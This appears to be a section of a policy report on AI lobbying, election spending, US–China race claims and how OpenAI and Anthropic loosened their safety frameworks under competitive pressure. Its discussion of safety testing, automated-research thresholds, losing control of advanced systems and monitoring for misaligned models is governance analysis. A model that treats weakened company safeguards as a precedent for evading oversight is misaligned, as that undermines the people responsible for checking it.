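The number of people lobbying on AI has grown quickly. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

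Tanglis and O'Grady's numbers don't establish their view that this lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. The numbers don't include what the lobbyists asked for, and many of the clients were hospitals, banks or manufacturers. AI also became far more important between 2022 and 2025, which would have attracted lobbyists even if lobbying had no effect.

Election money is easier to connect to a position. Most of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and less transparent groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

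Two networks with opposite aims dominated the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

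Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it.

Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The AI groups' record was poor in these closer races:

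| Race | Candidate | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, with a pro-data center group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
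| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and that on the same night voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A high overall win rate for the super PACs would not prove him wrong. The journalist Molly White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, the model for Leading the Future, improve their record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

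The money may have had influence even where it didn't win elections. White attributes much of the crypto groups' power in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them, and a legislator who watched $8 million go into defeating Bores might well hesitate to sponsor a similar law. But the super PACs can't explain why federal policy turned in early 2025, because Leading the Future didn't exist until that August. Earlier gifts are a more plausible explanation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's early spending clearly gave it influence over policy. The fund raised $239 million in total, however, so these gifts can't have made the companies stand out much.

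The midterms offer a partial test. If election money was holding back regulation, its failure in the midterms should make the next Congress more willing to regulate, even if competition with China remains as intense. But Democrats also won control of Congress, so any new rules might be due to the change of party.

### Is China racing toward AGI?

The race narrative combines two claims. The first, that Chinese companies compete hard with American ones, is clearly true. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Graylin, 2026) puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2–3 months, down from 12–14. The second claim is that the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI first to gain a lasting strategic advantage, but little public evidence supports it.

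China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though Transformer reads the cautious wording as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any one approach. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found that most of the country's influential policy advisers weren't convinced AGI was close. They saw no sign of an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The government also hasn't moved to concentrate the country's computing power, a step that a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

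The chief executives of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that their companies want to build AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution acknowledged this in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, but argued that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about other races, such as the race to make models more efficient.

Spending also suggests that China is not rushing to build AGI. Chan cites an estimate that large American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, planned in 2025 to spend a little over $50 billion over three years. A shortage of chips could explain the low spending better than a lack of ambition, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. But after the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips in China,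 the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them, and Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would presumably have let companies buy the chips, unless it had decided that a domestic chip industry would help it more in a longer race.

This evidence has limits. The historical account and one of the main arguments that China isn't racing both come from Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they aren't independent. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and he favors narrower export controls. A secret program also wouldn't appear in a published plan. Still, an American company delayed three months by safety testing might reasonably fear losing customers to a Chinese competitor. On this evidence, it has much less reason to say that the delay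 would give China permanent dominance.

Graylin also disputes the claim that China would race ahead without rules. He argues that China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world and that the government reviews models before public release.

### Sincere belief and self-fulfilling fears

Many people who believe the AI race is real have no AI product to sell. In a review of the academic and policy literature, He and Heeks found that the idea of an "AI cold war" came largely from state actors and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. Their review lists the commercial interests of technology firms among the critics' objections. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) describes a congressional hearing at which Representative John Moolenaar and think tank chair Dmitri Alperovitch both spoke of a race that the United States had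 to win.

Officials may have picked up the idea from companies, or companies may have learned which argument officials liked to hear. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a 2026 study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that senators and company witnesses shared a belief in "AI nationalism", the idea that American companies build technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This suggests that companies were at least partly taking advantage of an existing fear.

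Even if the race narrative began as a lobbying tactic, it could create the race it describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, whether or not it is racing now. In one small sign of this, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If the narrative did begin as lobbying, then lobbying in one country would have weakened the case for safeguards in another by creating real race pressure.

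### Commercial interest or exposure to rivals

Regulatory capture and race pressure as a shared cause can both explain why a company opposes a rule, but they imply different patterns of opposition. If race pressure is the reason, opposition should be strongest where rivals are closest and ease when a company has a comfortable lead. If commercial interest is the reason, opposition should depend on how much the rule would cost the company, regardless of its lead.

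The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and Amodei's company all appeal to American leadership in the dispute over chip sales to China, and each supports the policy that suits its business. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, accepts controls on the most advanced chips but wants American technology to spread abroad. Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese model developers and sells no chips, described selling chips to China as "mortgaging our future as a country", as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported. He may sincerely think the controls protect the country, even though they also hold back his competitors.

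The case is less clear for domestic regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and compete with each other and with the same Chinese developers. Yet OpenAI's president funds one super PAC network and Anthropic's chief executive funds the other. Race pressure alone can't explain that difference, and neither can a simple version of commercial interest. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a large company may want to turn its existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. The leaders may also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

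OpenAI's change of position fits both explanations. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls a minor safety provision. The race could explain the change, because OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023 and much closer competitors a year later. But regulation had also gone from an idea in 2023 to actual bills in 2024 that could cost the company money.

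A better test of companies' motives would be how they respond to a rule that binds every serious competitor. A company that cuts corners only because it fears its rivals should welcome the rule, while one that is protecting its profits should still oppose it. SB 1047 was fairly close to such a rule, because it would have covered all the leading American developers. That left China as the main rival its opponents could point to, and Chinese models were further behind in 2024 than they are now. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the campaign against the bill, doesn't develop frontier models, though it invests in companies that do. The campaign therefore looks more like an industry protecting its interests than companies opposing the bill because they feared losing a race.

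Capture could still be part of a shared cause. American AI companies are racing one another, whatever China is doing. If that race gives them a reason to cut their own testing and also to lobby against rules that would slow them down, it weakens both safeguards. In that case, the race narrative is the coupling factor, because companies use it to pass the pressure on to the government. Limits on lobbying, or better public information about China, could then protect regulation from the race without making the companies more careful.

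## The case for light regulation in a real race

Advocates of light regulation argue that China is a serious rival in AI, that losing to it would be dangerous, and that most of the proposed rules would do more harm than good. This argument could be right even if it also serves companies' interests. If so, a government that drops those rules has made a sound decision, and no safeguard has failed.

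### Why a government might choose fewer rules

David Sacks, a technology investor, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That June he said that only China could really compete with the United States in talent, chips, power generation and the other building blocks of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*.

David Sacks thinks the American lead is thin. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him in June 2026 putting it at "six to nine months" and adding that "every month counts". He warned that the US could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", which would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The next month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks and became the first Chinese model to top Frontend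 Code Arena, a ranking for web development. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks called this "concerning".

On this view, leading the AI race matters because the leader gains security and sets the terms for everyone else. According to the White House's AI Action Plan, the country that builds the biggest AI sector will set global AI standards and benefit economically and militarily (cited in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argues that AI will reflect the winner's values, and he expects it to become a tool of global surveillance if China wins (Senate Commerce Committee, *We Must Do Both*).

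Advocates also doubt that lawmakers know enough to write good rules yet. In *Will AI’s Future be American?*, Cruz points to the internet, which Washington regulated lightly in the 1990s and American companies went on to dominate. His SANDBOX Act would let AI developers ask for two-year waivers from federal rules that get in their way. Congress would receive reports on which rules agencies waived most often and could decide whether to change them permanently.

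Early rules may also protect established companies from competition. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, quoted him approvingly in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. In a separate article, it explains how this could happen without any bad faith. Safety advocates want rules to prevent harm, and large companies may support the same rules because smaller rivals will struggle to pay for compliance. Economists call this a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, after the illegal liquor sellers and the preachers who both gained from bans on legal sales. R Street therefore sees regulatory capture as a reason to have fewer rules.

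AI would still be subject to existing law if there were fewer new rules. Cruz notes that criminal, tort, contract, child safety and consumer protection laws already apply to it, and he considers AI-specific state laws "needlessly duplicative and punitive". R Street would add private governance, in which insurers and standards bodies compete to set rules that customers trust.

### Three assumptions about speed

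Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks an extreme version of this argument that he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In that version, each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that early oversight could remove. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, says it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

- A burst of speed produces a durable lead that rivals can't quickly close.
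- Rules slow development enough to matter. (Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, although it assumes that rules cause a lot of drag.)
- Getting there first adds more security than fast, lightly supervised development takes away.

He concludes that all three assumptions fail. Few advocates say anything so absolute. Under Cruz's bill, for example, companies with a waiver would still have to limit risks to health and consumers. But the case's arguments about China need some version of each assumption.

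### How long an American lead lasts

Abiri's best-known figure is that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. It comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index and is based on a single leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The top American model's lead there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

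Those are percentages of a chess-style rating, so they mean little by themselves. Top models scored very roughly 1,300 at the time. At that level, voters went from preferring the American model about two times in three to slightly more than half the time.

Abiri also cites two standard tests. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. By then, however, the best models were nearing full marks on both, which left little room for a gap.

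The evidence from 2026 supports Abiri's conclusion better than his own figures do. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong*, Naam (2026) judged in March that open-weight models, which anyone can download and mostly come from Chinese companies, were perhaps three months behind the best American ones. Graylin estimated the gap between the two countries at 2–3 months. Even Sacks puts it at under a year. Kimi K3 has since led on some tests, though a high place on a coding leaderboard doesn't make a model the best overall. Nobody in this dispute now claims a lead of several years.

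A thin lead can support either side. Abiri takes it to mean that deregulation gains the United States very little, while Sacks takes it to mean that the country can't risk any delay. Who is right depends partly on the kind of delay. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries otherwise progress at the same pace. A one-month review before each release would make every American model a month late, so the lead would drop to seven months and stay there. A ten-month review would put China ahead at once. A rule that slowed American research by 5% would shorten the lead by about 0.6 months each year, so the lead would last about 13 years.

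Arbel and Tokson, law professors at Alabama and Utah, think it is wrong to picture AI development as a race. The space race ended, in effect, when Americans walked on the Moon, but AI has no finish line. They argue that a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Few people who talk about winning the race say they want any of these.

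Sacks has described a more peaceful way to win, through market share. He said in 2025 that the United States would have won if its companies held, say, 80% of the world market in five years, and that things would have gone very wrong if Huawei did, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a company could hold such a share for long, because AI models don't become much more useful as more people use them, and customers switch easily. Their argument is more convincing for models than for chips, which Huawei makes, because a customer that has built its software around one kind of chip can't switch so easily.

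Arbel and Tokson also argue that developing AI faster can help a rival keep up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Rivals also learn by distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges.

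If Chinese progress depends on American progress, a rule that slowed American companies would slow Chinese ones too, and the American lead would shrink less than the example above suggests. But Kimi K3 took first place in some areas. A company that can do that doesn't need an American model to copy in those areas, and would probably keep going if the Americans paused.

### Chips and self-improving AI

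Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept technological leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make advanced chips, because these depend on huge investments and on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. They contrast this with AI, where ideas spread through papers, products and job changes. But AI runs on the advanced chips those machines make.

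Abiri himself reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. He argues that capacity matters little, since Chinese models caught up anyway. He cites DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's o1 after spending about $6 million on training, while American competitors spent roughly $100 million. He concedes that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher.

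However, benchmarks compare each country's best model and don't measure how many copies a country can run. With ten times the capacity, a country can serve far more users, run more AI agents and try more research ideas, even if its rival has an equally good model. Abiri's tenfold figure dates from spring 2025, but the large gap in planned spending that Chan described in 2026 suggests that the advantage remains.

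So computing capacity may well sustain an American lead, but that is a weaker reason to drop safety rules. The lead would depend on chips, data centers and electricity, and testing a model for dangerous abilities uses very little of these. A government could speed up permits for power plants and still require tests. In 2025, Anthropic made a similar request, urging the White House to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and build up the government's ability to assess powerful models.

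A lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. The company in front would use its better models to build the next ones and pull further ahead. Even a lead that stays the same length would matter more as progress accelerated. A country six months ahead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capabilities double every year, and eight times as capable if they double every two months.

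Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent a runaway lead. They think electricity and industrial capacity will become the bottleneck, and that China may have the advantage there. (They overstate this by writing that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added roughly a third of that amount.) Naam found in March 2026 that no AI company had shown it could turn its lead into faster progress. That was a fair point about the leaderboards of the time, but this could change once AI does much more of the research.

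Sacks would have trouble using this argument himself. In August 2025, he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had failed because the leading models were clustering together and companies kept overtaking one another. The economics blog Marginal Revolution endorsed his post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). If Sacks was right, no lead is likely to be decisive. A lead could matter a great deal if he was wrong, but the case for oversight would then also be strongest, because the leading companies would be building systems that improve faster than anyone can check them.

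### What rules cost

Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation, but much of his evidence doesn't come from AI regulation. IBM cut the time it took to clear data for use by more than half after adopting data-provenance standards, but it adopted them voluntarily. He introduces one survey as early data from "AI-specific regulation", but it covered digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. He also cites a meta-analysis that found environmental rules benefit innovation, but a review he cites found their effects on competitiveness generally small.

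Abiri's evidence from finance is better. Britain's financial regulator runs a sandbox in which firms test new products under supervision. Firms that took part raised about 15% more funding and waited 40% less time for authorization. But Cruz also cites Britain's sandboxes, as a model for his bill. A sandbox combines supervision with relief from ordinary rules, so its success supports flexible regulation more than either Abiri's or Cruz's position.

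Two of Abiri's other examples could also support the case for light regulation. He points out that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set deadlines and funded faster reviews. But 9.9 months is still longer than the entire lead that Sacks describes. As evidence that China regulates AI too, Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. Most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to file. A new approval system could therefore be very slow at first and tolerable later, but the early delays would still worry anyone who thinks the next year will decide the race.

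Abiri accepts that bad rules can do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. This supports what Vance and R Street say about small firms. It is less relevant to rules that cover only the most powerful models, since the companies that can afford to train those models can also pay for testing.

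For his own evidence on cost, Cruz compares the United States with Europe. He says that the American and EU economies were almost the same size in 1993, that the American one is now more than 50% larger, and that heavy regulation killed Europe's technology industry. The gap looks much smaller after adjusting for prices, and Cruz himself gives half the credit to the boom in shale oil and gas. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's weakness in technology mostly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets.

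### Whether existing law is enough

People can often sue already if an AI product defrauds or injures them, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful. But courts usually act after the harm, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay, as Askell and colleagues pointed out. Existing law also has gaps. Cruz helped write the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove sexual deepfakes when victims report them, presumably because he thought older laws weren't enough.

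R Street's alternative, private governance, could fail under race pressure along with the companies' own testing, though it might work well in calmer markets. It relies on insurers and certifiers staying strict to protect their credibility. In Rasmussen's shipping cases, however, competition neutralized insurers in the slump of the 1980s. R Street also names credit-rating agencies as a model, but before the 2008 crisis those agencies competed for the banks' business and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

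### Whether being first makes a country safer

Governments have long seen superior weapons as protection. Abiri traces the idea to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a much stronger country can get what it wants without fighting, and that a weaker one would be foolish to fight it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied similar reasoning to military AI when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

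Abiri replies that deregulation would lead to more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems nobody can control. Arbel and Tokson add that a country that feared a rival's superweapon might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks. These are mostly forecasts, as are the benefits Hegseth expects, so this assumption is the hardest of the three to test.

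Abiri's evidence that AI spreads quickly also creates a problem for his own side. If a Chinese model that anyone can download will have the same dangerous ability in three months, an American rule that keeps the ability out of American products delays access by only three months. The delay could still be useful, for instance for repairing software before attackers get better tools. Other rules, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, work no matter whose model a criminal uses. And if the main danger is losing control of the most advanced systems, it will probably appear first at the leading companies, where domestic rules apply.

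### What removing a weak rule changes

Repealing a rule weakens safeguards only if the rule was protecting someone. Suppose a company's testing misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. If a rule catches half of those cases, 15% get through, and repealing it doubles that to 30%. If the rule catches only one in twenty, repeal raises the figure from 28.5% to 30%.

Sacks wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies". Arbel and Tokson describe the same order as imposing "basic safety reporting requirements". If their description is right, the order probably cost a large developer very little, and Trump can't have sped up American AI much by revoking it. But a reporting rule does little to stop a dangerous release directly, and its value depends on what officials do with the reports. Critics who say the order was cheap to comply with therefore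 can't assume that it gave much protection.

The race may also matter less to the case for light regulation than its advocates suggest. The complaints that rules are premature, burden small firms and duplicate other laws would apply even if China had no AI industry. Cruz's model is the internet policy of the 1990s, when the United States had no comparable rival in that field. Officials who found those complaints persuasive might have loosened AI rules without any race. If so, we would expect them to have loosened rules for other industries too.

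If the rules that governments removed gave little protection, removing them did little to weaken regulation. The race could still have weakened it by stopping governments from writing better rules. Abiri believes this happened, at least internationally, and notes that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again. This claim is harder to test, because it requires guessing what governments would have agreed to if they had not been worried about falling behind.

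## Did competition weaken company safety commitments?

Changes to company safety commitments are easier to trace than the race's effect on regulation, because nobody can check what rules governments would have written without a race. Frontier AI companies publish their safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic also list many of their changes to them and give reasons. Both have loosened commitments since the start of 2025, and both now let their rivals' behavior affect how careful they have to be.

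Competition didn't necessarily cause every change. The best evidence is a written clause that mentions competitors, because it makes a safeguard depend on what rivals do, whatever the company's motives. A company's stated motive is weaker evidence, since the company may find it easier to blame rivals than its budget. Motives that journalists report from unnamed insiders are weaker still, and the fact that a change happened in a year with many releases proves very little.

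### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Under the first version, OpenAI would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) allows the company to release a model with "High" capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 ratings already took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

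The clause about rivals was new. If another company releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this.

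The first condition is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, while those on an equally capable rival model stop 40%. Anyone who fails with OpenAI's model can try the rival's, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 50% would add little risk. The argument fails if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model. It is also weak for systems that cause harm on their own, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger of the first.

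The framework also lets rivals affect OpenAI's decisions about safeguards. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't clearly apply the three conditions to this step, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release decision without any public announcement.

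Still, the clause is only a permission. Adopting it didn't lower the safeguards on any particular model.

Other changes in 2025 had little visible connection to rivals. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, arguing that it didn't fit the definition and needed society-wide solutions. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list, partly because outsiders can't study nuclear weapons properly without classified information. It also gave AI self-improvement its own category and required protection against misaligned models in some large internal deployments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together but not much of a commitment, because it gave so little detail about how sure OpenAI must be that safeguards work.

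Regulation later led OpenAI to restore one of the dropped risks to its written policies. In May 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California and EU law. The document covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, and classifies a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe. Its rules on accepting risk contain no exception for rivals' conduct. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it. The Preparedness Framework also remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

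### Shorter tests and late safety reports

OpenAI's 2025 framework relies more on automated tests, which every covered model must take before release. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and expert attempts to break the safeguards, happens when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. OpenAI said it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. It attributed the faster pace to technical advances and didn't mention rivals.

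The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That April, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Both explanations could be true, since a company under pressure to release faster has more reason to automate. The number of days alone doesn't show whether the tests got worse.

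In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of more thorough ones and better methods. The looser rule may therefore have improved the testing, although a company that wanted to spend less on tests could give the same reason.

Safety documentation was also sometimes late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. These cases are consistent with companies rushing to release products before the documentation was ready, but the timing is the only evidence of that. The companies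 may have treated the reports as a low priority, which could happen even without close rivals.

### Anthropic's conditions for delaying a model

Anthropic's change was more fundamental because it affected its framework's central promise. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

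Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists when Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model. The last row of the table below is not on that list but follows from it.

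| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has the lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
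| The race is close and a competitor lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

Suppose Anthropic needs four months to make a new model acceptably safe. The old policy would have required it to wait all four months. Under the new policy, if Anthropic has a two-month lead over a careless rival, it must delay by two months at most. If the two companies are level, it doesn't have to delay at all, so the promise weakens as competitive pressure increases.

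Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem", similar to the one Askell and colleagues described in 2019. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

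Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So the company loosened its promise because of pressure it expected, without claiming that the old promise had already forced it to fall behind. In explaining its reason, the company referred to other AI developers and did not mention China. The pressure could exist even if every frontier company were American.

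The conditions support Anthropic's explanation, because a company that only wanted to save money would have little reason to promise a delay when its rivals also have strong safeguards. But the promise may commit Anthropic to little, because it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

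Anthropic also found it hard to say in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as saying that its capability thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. This difficulty explains why Anthropic replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement to argue that a model is safe, but not why a delay should end when the company loses its lead.

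The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI credited the policy with more transparency and honesty but saw a risk that other companies would weaken their own commitments in response. Such a response would resemble the imitation that Fernández Domingos and Han saw in their experimental race, though one company's change could have many causes.

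Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in December, keeps the same conditions for delay. A passage added in April says Anthropic may pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but does not require it to.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The revision began to matter in practice in November 2026, when a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale stated that the company had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One way to meet the threshold is for AI to help double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had not observed a doubling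 in its current models.

Anthropic had tied required safeguards to a similar threshold in 2025, and under its old promise it would have had to stop if those safeguards weren't ready. The current policy calls for detailed logs of critical development work, ambitious security research, alignment assessments and stronger testing of safeguards, but it doesn't require a halt. Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a voluntary delay in training the next model.

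Measurement also mattered in this case. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to confidential data and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it considered was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

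Probably no test could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic had also changed the threshold's definition in July, excluding cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace from rising. It wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change could have made the threshold harder to meet, but the company declared it met four months later, which is at least some evidence that it didn't change the definition just to avoid meeting it.

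### Safeguards that companies added

Companies also added safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a risk report every three to six months, and the company aims to have outsiders review each one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company monitors its internal use of AI and where its arguments for safety might fail. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews and has had to approve the reviewers.

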